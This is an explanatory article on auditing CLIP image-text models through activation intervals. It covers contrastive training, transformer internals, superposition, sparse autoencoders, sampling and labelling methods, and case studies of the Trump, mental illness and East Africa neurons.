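# Activation intervals in CLIP: recording and auditing what an image-text model encodes

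## What is CLIP, and what can be recorded inside it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that place images and texts in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog is near the sentence "a photo of a dog" and far from "a photo of a bus". OpenAI released the first models in 2021, and other companies and research groups have since trained many more using the same approach. The developers know only part of what these models have learned from their training data. To find out more, researchers record the activations of a model's units on many images. A *unit* is any internal component that produces a number for an image, and that number is its *activation*. The researchers then look at images from every part of a unit's range, from strongly negative activations to strongly positive ones. Each part is called an *activation interval*.

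### Training on matched pairs

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and both embeddings have the same length. The usual measure of how well an image and a text match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the embedding of an image $I$ as $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ and that of a text $t$ as $M_{\text{text}}(t)$. With $u$ for the first and $v$ for the second, their cosine similarity is

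$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of $B$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. That gives a table with $B$ true pairs on the diagonal and $B^2-B$ mismatches everywhere else. The *contrastive* loss is low when the diagonal stands out:

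$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well image $i$ can be matched to its own text among those in the batch, the second how well text $i$ can be matched to its own image, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. Training uses no object labels. It favours whatever helps to separate one pair from the others, which could be the breed of a dog, the style of a photograph or a watermark in the corner. It gives little incentive to encode details that have no bearing on captions. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) goes further, stating that such encoders capture only what alt-text (the short description attached to a web image) describes, and that they fail on fine spatial distinctions. "Only" is probably too strong, since a visual detail can help to predict a caption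 without appearing in it.

A trained model can classify images into categories that nobody specified during training, hence the name *zero-shot classification*. To choose between Chihuahua, tabby cat and bus, the user writes each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the three sentences through the text encoder and picks the one most similar to the image. If the similarities were 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented numbers) and $\gamma$ were 100, the probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. A small difference in angle therefore determines the result, which is always one of the listed labels, even when none of them fits the image.

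### Where CLIP-style encoders work in 2026

CLIP's training method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) presents an encoder with 1.2 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released in November 2026. Mistral trained it with the same loss on images and texts from a pool of about 7.6 billion pairs, then on video. Like other CLIP models, it is used to search image collections by text, classify images zero-shot, remove near-duplicates and curate datasets. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) lists object detection, segmentation, video understanding and image generation as other tasks that use CLIP's representations.

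CLIP probably reaches the most people through multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models. In each, a small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. They trained the projector alone, then together with the language model, and left the encoder unchanged throughout. The language model in such a system receives the image only through the encoder, so it inherits the encoder's blind spots and odd associations.

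*LLaVA-UHD v4* calls encoders of this kind the dominant choice for these models, but some models are moving away from them. Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found that this works as well as using a pretrained encoder, given the same total compute. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder. However, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) found a large benefit from putting a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, Google's relative of CLIP, in front of a small language model. With the encoder, seeing the image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%, while without it, seeing the image added two or three points. The models were small and the training runs short, but a ready-made encoder clearly saves a modest project a lot of work, which is a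 good reason to expect CLIP-style encoders to stay in use.

### From patches to an embedding

Most current CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N=HW/P^2$ square patches with sides of $P$ pixels. In ViT-B/32, a 224 by 224 image gives 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a *patch token*, and the model adds to it a second vector that encodes the patch's position. A fiftieth token, the *class token* or CLS token, starts out identical for every image and collects information about the whole image.

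These 50 vectors form the *residual stream*, so called because each layer adds its result to what is already there and overwrites nothing. Gandelsman and colleagues write layer $l$ as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the only step where tokens exchange information. For each token, each of the layer's 12 *attention heads* computes a set of weights over all 50 tokens and adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and maps the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the activations of the layer's *MLP neurons*. After 12 layers, the model discards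 the patch tokens and multiplies the CLS token by a matrix, the final projection, to get the embedding that it compares with texts.

The older ResNet version uses a convolutional network instead of a transformer. The network slides small learned filters over the image to produce a grid of positions with many channels, and each channel is a neuron. A single attention layer at the end pools the grid into one vector (*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, 2025).

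Since each layer only adds its output to the running sum, the transformer's embedding is a sum of contributions from every head and every MLP. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to replace the direct contribution of all MLPs with its average over many images. The zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-L/14 model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the last four attention layers reduced accuracy drastically. MLP neurons also affect the embedding indirectly, because later layers use their outputs, but a neuron that responds strongly to a concept may contribute little to the embedding directly.

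A researcher with the model's weights can record almost all of this. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, saves intermediate activations for more than 75 vision models, including CLIP. ViT-B/32 has 36,864 MLP neurons, each with one value for each of 50 tokens, so a single image produces about 1.8 million numbers. How to reduce a unit's 50 values to one per image is part of the sampling procedure. The possible intervals also depend on where activations are recorded. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so an MLP neuron can have strongly negative activations only before that function, whereas a coordinate of the residual stream has no such limit.

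### Neurons and superposition

A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer in the original model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for coordinates that the architecture makes special. GELU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect a concept to line up with one neuron. The residual stream has no special coordinates, because rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

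Even MLP neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one in an older vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. When each property was absent 90% of the time,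 the network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an input with one property at full strength also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. Rare properties seldom occur together, so this interference does little harm to the network's performance. But it makes activation intervals harder to interpret, because a weak activation may reflect a faint trace of the unit's main concept or leakage from a different one.

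Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron facing four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for one input, the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The argument concerns language models with a cross-entropy loss, but it plausibly applies to CLIP too, because CLIP's contrastive loss is a cross-entropy over the batch.

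### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and the directions do not coincide with neurons, one has to search for them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that does this for one layer at a time. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of ViT-B/32. In slightly altered notation, their decomposition of a token's activation vector $x$ is

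$$x=\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,d_j+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary. Each entry in this dictionary is called a *feature*, and its activation $f_j(x)$ measures how much of that direction the input contains. The bias $b$ is the same for all inputs, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the layer's activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has coordinates. One of the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained has 64 features per coordinate, or 49,152 in total.

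With so many directions available, a good reconstruction is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. The features become worth inspecting under a *sparsity* constraint, which allows only a few to be active on any one input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) compares the two usual ways of enforcing this constraint.

An *L1 penalty* adds the sum of all feature activations, times a constant $\lambda$, to the squared reconstruction error. Features that reduce the error by less than they add to the penalty go to zero, but the remaining features shrink too. For one isolated feature of true strength $a$, the recorded activation $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ is $a-\lambda/2$, which is always too low. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise states that L1 autoencoders in general systematically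 underestimate how much of a feature is present.

*Top-K* has no penalty, which removes the shrinkage. It keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active features is fixed in advance. Whether a feature is kept therefore depends on the other features, and a moderately strong one can be set to zero in a crowded image but stay active in a plain one. Some features stop being among the $k$ largest for any input and "die". Gao and colleagues, working on language models, found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest autoencoder with them.

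*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) also builds sparsity into CLIP from the start, but that does not help with the ordinary models already in use.

### What an auditor is looking for

None of these units comes with a description. The contrastive loss compares final embeddings and does not depend on how the layers in between divide up the computation. Swapping two MLP neurons along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so a neuron's number carries no meaning. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), training an SAE needs only unlabelled activations. This makes the method easy to apply, but it leaves the features unnamed, and someone has to work out from the images what each one responds to.

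An *audit* is a systematic search for what a model encodes, especially biases and shortcuts that its users would want to know about. A shortcut is a cue that happens to go with the right answer, such as water in the background when the task is to recognise water birds. Ordinary bias tests check for biases that someone already suspects, but OpenAI warned in its 2021 account of the neurons in a ResNet version of CLIP that many biased behaviours are hard to anticipate. It had found several by examining individual neurons. The neurons included a harmless "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to the costumed character, drawings of him and the written word "spider", but also a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

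The boldest version of the idea would be a complete list of a model's features that could be used to guarantee the model won't behave dangerously. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* calls this an ambitious dream, and earlier work on CLIP's neurons had already given reason to doubt that such a list could be completed. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron when they searched for one.

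## How are images collected for each activation interval?

To see what a unit responds to across its whole range, a researcher needs a fair sample of images from every activation interval. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) developed a method for collecting such a sample for a single neuron of InceptionV1, an image classifier that predates CLIP. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied the method to CLIP's ResNet version in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They argued that researchers should look at images on which a neuron fires weakly, almost fires or has a strongly negative activation, as well as those on which it fires hardest.

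The method plots *concept share* against activation. Concept share is the fraction of images in an interval that show a given concept, such as a dog or a flag. It estimates $P(\text{concept}\mid\text{activation})$.

### The procedure

1. Choose a unit and the point in the network at which to record it.
2. Reduce the unit's values over the patches of an image to one number, $a$.
3. Run a trial batch of images to find the range of $a$, and divide the range into intervals.
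4. Stream the *probing dataset*, the full collection of images, through the model and count how many images fall in each interval. Call the count for interval $b$ $N_b$.
5. While streaming, keep a random sample of $n$ images from each interval.
6. Shuffle the samples together, hide the activations and have someone label each image for the concept.
7. Bring the activations back. If $k_b$ of the $n$ images from interval $b$ show the concept, the concept share is $\hat p_b=k_b/n$.

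Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Goh and colleagues describe going through the dataset until they found an image with the activation they wanted, which gives a random sample only if the images are in random order. ImageNet's first categories are fish, so if the images are in their usual order, the first hundred that fall in a weak interval could well all be fish.

*Reservoir sampling* avoids this. The first $n$ images in an interval all go into its sample. After that, the $N$th image to arrive goes in with probability $n/N$, replacing a random image already there. Each image in the sample therefore stays with probability $1-\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n}=1-\frac{1}{N}$. Its overall chance of being in the sample falls from $n/(N-1)$ to $n/N$, the same as the new image's.

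A researcher who stores the activations can choose the intervals afterwards. Storing one two-byte number per image for each of the 36,864 MLP neurons in ViT-B/32 takes about 74 gigabytes for a million images. Storing a number for each of the 50 tokens would take 3.7 terabytes.

The probing dataset matters as much as the sampling. Goh and colleagues had a validation set from the same distribution as CLIP's training data, but most outsiders have to use a different dataset. The share of images in an interval that show a concept depends on how common that concept is in the dataset. Suppose 30% of the images in some interval show flags. If the dataset had twice as many flags relative to everything else, that share would be about 46%, even though the model was the same.

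### One number per image

Every way of reducing a unit's 50 values in ViT-B/32 to a single number loses something.

In the last layer, the class token's value is the natural one to record, because the model discards the patch tokens straight afterwards. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) recorded only this value for the last MLP layer of a ViT-B/16 classifier for that reason, and averaged over positions for a ResNet. In earlier layers, the class token's value may miss a lot that the model has detected in patches but not yet passed on. *Prisma* reports that, in sparse autoencoders for CLIP, deeper layers use more features on the class token and fewer on the patch tokens.

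Averaging activations over patches hides small objects. If one patch has an activation of 10 and the other 48 have 0, the mean is about 0.2, the same as if every patch had an activation of about 0.2. An image of a distant bird would then end up in the same interval as an image of a vaguely feathery texture.

The maximum preserves the response to the bird but not how many patches that response covers, and it is sensitive to noise. If each of the 49 patches independently had a 1% chance of crossing some threshold by accident, 39% of images would have at least one patch above it. The maximum also leaves very few images in the negative intervals, since it is strongly negative only when all 49 patches are. Recording three numbers per image, the maximum, the minimum and the class token's value, avoids most of these problems.

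Cammarata and colleagues could avoid the choice because they used crops the size of the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. The neuron has just one value for such a crop. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) likewise crops each image to the region where the neuron's activation is highest. Crops are riskier with a transformer, because attention can bring information into a patch token from anywhere in the image. The labeller may see a crop of empty sky when its token is responding to the aeroplane next to it.

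### Where to put the boundaries

Goh and colleagues divided the range from the most inhibitory to the most excitatory activation into buckets of equal width and took a fixed number of images from each. Because a neuron's raw scale is arbitrary, they gave activations in standard deviations from zero, dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. This keeps zero in place, which matters because the ResNet applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The negative half of their plots shows values from before this step.

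Activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, so standard deviations can mislead readers who assume a bell curve. Cammarata and colleagues found that their neuron's positive activations followed an exponential distribution, and Goh and colleagues report that the tails of CLIP's neurons tend to do the same. For a purely exponential unit, about one value in 150 is more than five standard deviations from zero, whereas in a normal distribution only about one in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

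This shape determines what each way of drawing the boundaries will pick up. Suppose that a million images have positive activations and that the fraction above $t$ is $e^{-t/s}$, where $s$ sets the scale. The largest activation will then be around $14s$. Five intervals could look like this:

| Scheme | Boundaries, in units of $s$ | Images in the lowest interval | Images in the highest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
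| Equal width | 2.8, 5.6, 8.4, 11.2 | 939,000 | 14 |
| Equal count (fifths) | 0.22, 0.51, 0.92, 1.61 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Clusters (k-means) | 0.60, 1.35, 2.37, 3.97 | 451,000 | 19,000 |

Equal-width intervals show the whole range of activations but heavily over-sample the strong end. With a target of 100 images per interval, the researcher selects all 14 images in the top interval, while an image in the lowest interval has about a 1 in 9,400 chance of being selected. Finding 100 images for the top interval would require searching about seven million images. Goh and colleagues likewise had to check millions of images to fill their most extreme buckets.

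Intervals with equal numbers of images have the opposite fault, because the top one is too wide. Four of the five intervals lie below $1.61s$, and the fifth runs from there to the maximum. Half the images in the fifth interval have activations below $2.3s$, and a random sample of 100 from it has less than a 1% chance of including any above $11.2s$. Percentiles work better when they concentrate on the tail. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for naming neurons automatically, includes a check with random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which in this example begin at $6.9s$, $4.6s$ and $3.0s$. However, these ranges are nested, so a fifth of the images in the top 5% also belong to the top 1%.

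Clustering lets the activations set the boundaries. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied k-means to a neuron's non-zero activations. This algorithm chooses groups so that the values in each are as close as possible to the group's average. They settled on five groups, because more groups mostly repeated the same labels, and used each group's smallest and largest values as the boundaries. Their intervals contain positions within images, not whole images. As the table shows, k-means gives the tail more room than fifths do, but everything above about $4s$ still ends up in one interval. The boundaries also differ from unit to unit, and La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels depend heavily on them. (*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* also speaks of clusters, but there the method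 groups strongly activating image patches by what they show and not by how strong the activation is.)

Some researchers define intervals as fractions of the maximum activation. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses images with at least 80% of a neuron's maximum activation as positive examples and those with at most 20% as negative ones, after trying looser cut-offs. If activations had an exponential tail, this method would select 14 positive examples from a million images and leave out the roughly 61,000 between the two cut-offs. Every boundary also depends on the image with the highest activation, so one unusual image can shift all the intervals.

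A simple compromise is to set the boundaries at the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If the tail is exponential, these boundaries are equally spaced, $2.3s$ apart, so they cover the range almost as evenly as equal-width intervals do. The count in each interval is known in advance, and no boundary depends on a single image. Negative activations need their own boundaries, and a sparse autoencoder feature, which is exactly zero on most images, needs a separate interval for zero.

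How much the rare strong activations matter is debatable. The neuron Cammarata and colleagues studied fired in only 11% of cases, and mostly very weakly. Instead of counting images, they suggest weighting each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's expected value, which is the level times its probability. In the example above, the lowest equal-width interval has 94% of the images but 77% of the total activation. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of their neuron's output, although strong activations were too rare to see on an ordinary probability plot. They call the measure a reasonable estimate of influence on the network, but caution that strong activations may matter even more, because later layers sometimes use only the largest value in a region.

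### Labelling without seeing the activations

The labeller should not know which interval an image came from. A labeller who expects a neuron to respond to dogs, and knows that a blurry brown shape activated it strongly, will probably see a dog. The images should also be shuffled, because a run of similar images reveals the interval even when the activation values are hidden.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing the activations: curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the neuron were outside the two groups it was expected to respond to. A visualisation of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves in many of these images, so some of its apparent errors were labelling errors.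 Cammarata had missed these curves partly because afterimages from labelling hundreds of curves made it hard to tell a subtle curve from an illusion.

Cammarata also labelled more than 1,500 images for the plots of CLIP neurons. Cammarata first picked out categories that stood out in the images, with the researchers' hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and then sorted the images into them. Hiding the activations prevents one kind of bias, but the categories still come from the same images used to test them. It would be cleaner to choose the categories from half of each sample and label the other half. A second labeller would also help, since disagreements between the two would give some idea of the error rate.

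That rate can be high. Oikarinen and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to mark images that showed clear-cut concepts such as lizards. About 13% of the answers were wrong. For a rare concept, this means that most of the positive answers are mistakes. If 1% of images show the concept and errors are independent, the probability that an image really shows it after $m$ raters have all said yes is

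$$\frac{0.01\times 0.87^m}{0.01\times 0.87^m+0.99\times 0.13^m}$$

This is 6% for one rater, 31% for two and 75% for three. Oikarinen and colleagues use this kind of calculation to combine ratings. Their best version takes the starting probability for each image from SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, and needed about a fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining them to reach the same accuracy. Raters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some images confuse everybody, so the third rater probably adds less than the formula suggests.

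### High precision can go with low recall

If a unit is a detector for some concept, one can ask how often it is right when its activation is in a given interval, and how many of the concept's images it catches there. *Precision* is the share of images in the interval that show the concept, so it is the same thing as concept share. *Recall* is the share of all the concept's images that fall in the interval:

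$$\text{recall}_b=\frac{N_b\,p_b}{\sum_j N_j\,p_j}$$

Papers differ in how they use these words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps their meanings because it treats the concept as a prediction of the unit's activation.

The two quantities can differ widely. For example, of a million images, 990,000 might fall in a weak interval, 9,900 in a medium one and 100 in a strong one. A labeller who looks at 100 images from each interval might find the concept in 1, 30 and 95 of them, respectively.

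| Interval | Images | Concept share | Estimated images with the concept | Share of all images with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 990,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 76.4% |
| Medium | 9,900 | 30% | 2,970 | 22.9% |
| Strong | 100 | 95% | 95 | 0.7% |

About 12,965 images show the concept, but only 0.7% of them are in the strong interval. The plot of concept share doesn't show this. It looks like the plot of an excellent detector because the share climbs from 1% to 95%. Pooling the 300 labelled images without accounting for the number of images in each interval would put the strong interval's share of images with the concept at 75% (95 of 126) instead of 0.7%.

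Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested how this kind of over-sampling affects scores for neuron descriptions. They started with correct descriptions and marked random extra images as showing the described concept, until twice as many images had that label. A reliable score should fall after this change. The correlation between labels and activations fell for 99.9% of units under uniform sampling, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and no correction was applied.

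Keeping the counts makes the correction possible, but the result is still imprecise. Only one of the 100 images sampled from the weak interval contained the concept, so the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from about 250 to 54,000 images. If we treat the other two shares as exact, the strong interval's recall could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if none of the 100 images had contained the concept, the confidence interval would have extended to 3.6%, or about 36,000 images. The strong interval has no sampling error because the labeller saw every image in it.

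Labelling errors also distort the estimates, especially in the weak interval. With a 13% error rate, a true share of 1% there would be measured as about 14%, mostly because of false positives, and the estimated number of images with the concept would rise from 9,900 to about 136,000. The measured share in the strong interval would fall only from 95% to 83%. Cammarata and colleagues left out a precision-recall curve because recall would have depended mainly on labelling errors among the huge number of images that barely activated the neuron. Goh and colleagues also warn that their plots show precision but not recall, because images of a rare category that the neuron misses are hard to see among the many images with activations near zero.

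Labelling more weakly activating images would help, but slowly. Estimating a share of 1% to within about a fifth of its value takes nearly 10,000 labels from the weak interval alone. *Importance sampling* needs fewer labels. The researcher picks likely informative images more often, then divides each image's weight by how much more likely it was to be picked. Sampling by interval with weights of $N_b/n$ is a crude version of the same idea. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues chose images by combining the unit's activation with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present, and needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling. But they were estimating the correlation between concept and activation, to which strong activations contribute a lot. Recall depends on the images that the unit barely responds to, so the reduction in labels may well be smaller for recall.

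### Starting from the concept

The other way to assess recall is to collect images of the concept, run them through the model and plot the distribution of their activations, which estimates $P(\text{activation}\mid\text{concept})$. Images that the unit misses then appear as a peak near zero instead of being hidden among a million others.

Goh and colleagues made a plot like this for one neuron. They searched Google Images for photographs of eleven public figures with the query "X giving a speech at a microphone", which kept the setting roughly constant. They then removed photographs without a clear view of the person's face and plotted the median activation for each person. They also used image search to check a category with only four examples in their interval sample, taking the first ten results for each of two search terms without looking at the activations.

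It is hard to find images that are typical of a concept, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be. A search engine tends to return clear, well-known pictures, and removing unclear ones by hand adds to this bias, so a unit's recall will probably look better than it is. Random sampling avoids the bias but takes a lot of labelling. In the worked example, where 1.3% of images show the concept, a labeller would have to go through about 7,700 images to find 100. Searching with CLIP itself would be quick but circular, because it would find the images in which CLIP already recognises the concept. Using SigLIP instead only partly solves this, since a model trained in a similar way may well miss the same images. Image generators can supply any number of examples, but their prompts don't list everything in the picture. An image made from the prompt "a kitchen" may contain a dog, and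 it would then be wrongly counted as an image without one.

The plot also needs a comparison group. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports, for neurons that CLIP-Dissect had named, how many images of the named concept reached 80% of the neuron's maximum activation. For one neuron with the label "restaurants", 55% of 140 restaurant images did, which sounds respectable until one sees that 59% of the other images did too. For a "bathroom" neuron, the figures were 93% and 44%. (These neurons clearly don't have the thin exponential tail assumed above.)

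A fully labelled dataset removes the need to search for images, at least for concepts that have labels. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on more than 700,000 ImageNet photographs. They plotted every image as a point, with the category of interest in a different colour. Monarch butterflies appeared in 59 of one unit's 60 top-activating images, but those 59 were fewer than 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images, and 72 monarch images had an activation of exactly zero. A much lower activation threshold would include at least 82% of the monarch images, but more than 99% of the images above it would show something else. These figures may still overstate how well the unit detects monarchs, because the study used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

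## What did activation intervals reveal about CLIP's neurons?

Goh and colleagues published the most detailed interval studies of CLIP's neurons in March 2021. They examined three neurons in RN50-x4, a ResNet version of CLIP. One responds to Donald Trump, one to mental illness and one to part of Africa. All three are in the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 neurons and feeds the attention layer that produces the embedding. The researchers sampled images from intervals of equal width and labelled them without seeing the activations.

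### The Trump neuron

Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron in RN50-x4 responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. They labelled about 650 images for it. Among those with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one in 900 images can activate the neuron this strongly, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the true figure is probably much smaller.

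The Trump neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. In a comparison of eleven public figures at microphones, its activation rose in this order: Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King Jr, Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Bannon, Pence and Trump. Clinton ran against Trump but ranks above Cruz, a Republican like Trump, so the neuron seems to track how closely the public connects someone with Trump, whether or not the two agree. But CLIP also responds to written words, so a sign with Trump's name on it in a photograph of Pence at a rally could activate the neuron too. Choosing photographs with a clear view of the face would not remove the sign, but cropping them to the face would have helped to separate the two explanations.

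The images with the strongest negative activations showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. The researchers had not expected images about black and gay rights to inhibit the neuron so consistently, and their sample contained only four. They then searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and found twenty more, with activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags and photographs of King consistently produced activations of −4 or lower, while a picture of black teenagers raising their fists produced only −2.5.

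Testing twenty more images was a reasonable check on a finding based on four. If all twenty had negative activations, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such images that inhibit the neuron would start at 83%. But the follow-up had no comparison group, such as photographs of protests about other causes, so it doesn't show whether images of these two causes in particular inhibit the neuron or whether images of crowds and placards generally do. The result for photographs of King makes the second explanation less likely.

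The top-activating images are enough to name this neuron correctly, but they don't show its graded response to Trump's associates or its opposite response to civil rights. An audit is meant to find associations like the one with civil rights.

### The mental illness neuron

The second neuron's strongest activations all came from images in categories of negative mental states. It responds to images of words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely", treatment words such as "therapy", and insults such as "psycho". Goh and colleagues found common negative emotions like sadness in the low to middle range. Sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs activate the neuron weakly. Many images with negative activations showed pleasant things, such as pets and travel, and the most negative activations came from exercise, sports and music events.

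The top-activating images alone would have suggested that the neuron detects a medical topic. The weaker intervals show that it also activates weakly for photographs of people who merely look unhappy. That could matter in a system that sorts photographs of people, because an ordinary face is likely to produce only a low activation.

Many of the images that activate the neuron most contain written words, whereas the negative ones seem to be mostly photographs of scenes. Some of what looks like a scale from misery to happiness may therefore be a contrast between text and photographs. Pictures of cheerful words would test this, since they should also have negative activations if the neuron responds to mood.

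### The East Africa neuron

RN50-x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for the one they call the East Africa neuron. The name is doubtful, since the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa.

The neuron's highest activations were mainly for flags, country names and other strong national associations, including maps, web domains, mobile phone companies and television networks. At medium activations, the images seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. This was the first neuron the researchers had studied closely in which the content changed distinctly between medium and strong activations.

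They suggest that the two kinds of image differ in how much they reveal about a place. Almost any picture of a person contains some information about ethnicity, which is weak evidence of a region, while a flag is rare but strong evidence. Some invented numbers show how this could produce the pattern. Suppose that one image in 1,000 comes from the region, that people of a certain appearance are in 60% of those images and 3% of all others, and that the flag is in 5% of those images and 0.001% of others. Then

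$$P(\text{region}\mid\text{appearance})\approx 2\%,\qquad P(\text{region}\mid\text{flag})\approx 83\%$$

Images with people of that appearance would also be about 500 times as common as images with the flag. If the neuron's activation rises with the strength of the evidence, images of people will fill the medium interval and images of the flag will fill the top one. The neuron would then have the same meaning in every interval, with only the evidence changing. This would still concern an auditor, because it means the model treats a person's appearance as a sign of where an image comes from.

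Someone might have suspected this from the top-activating images, because Goh and colleagues also mention people of African descent among the things that activate the neuron most. But those images would not have shown that ethnicity dominates the medium interval, which contains far more images.

The finding has a weakness that the Trump study partly avoided. A labeller can only guess at ethnicity from a photograph, and the guess may be based partly on clothes, buildings and landscape, any of which could be the real cause of the neuron's activation. Photographs of different people in the same setting, like those of the public figures at microphones, would have been a better test. The researchers say they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the subtleties of the other two Africa neurons.

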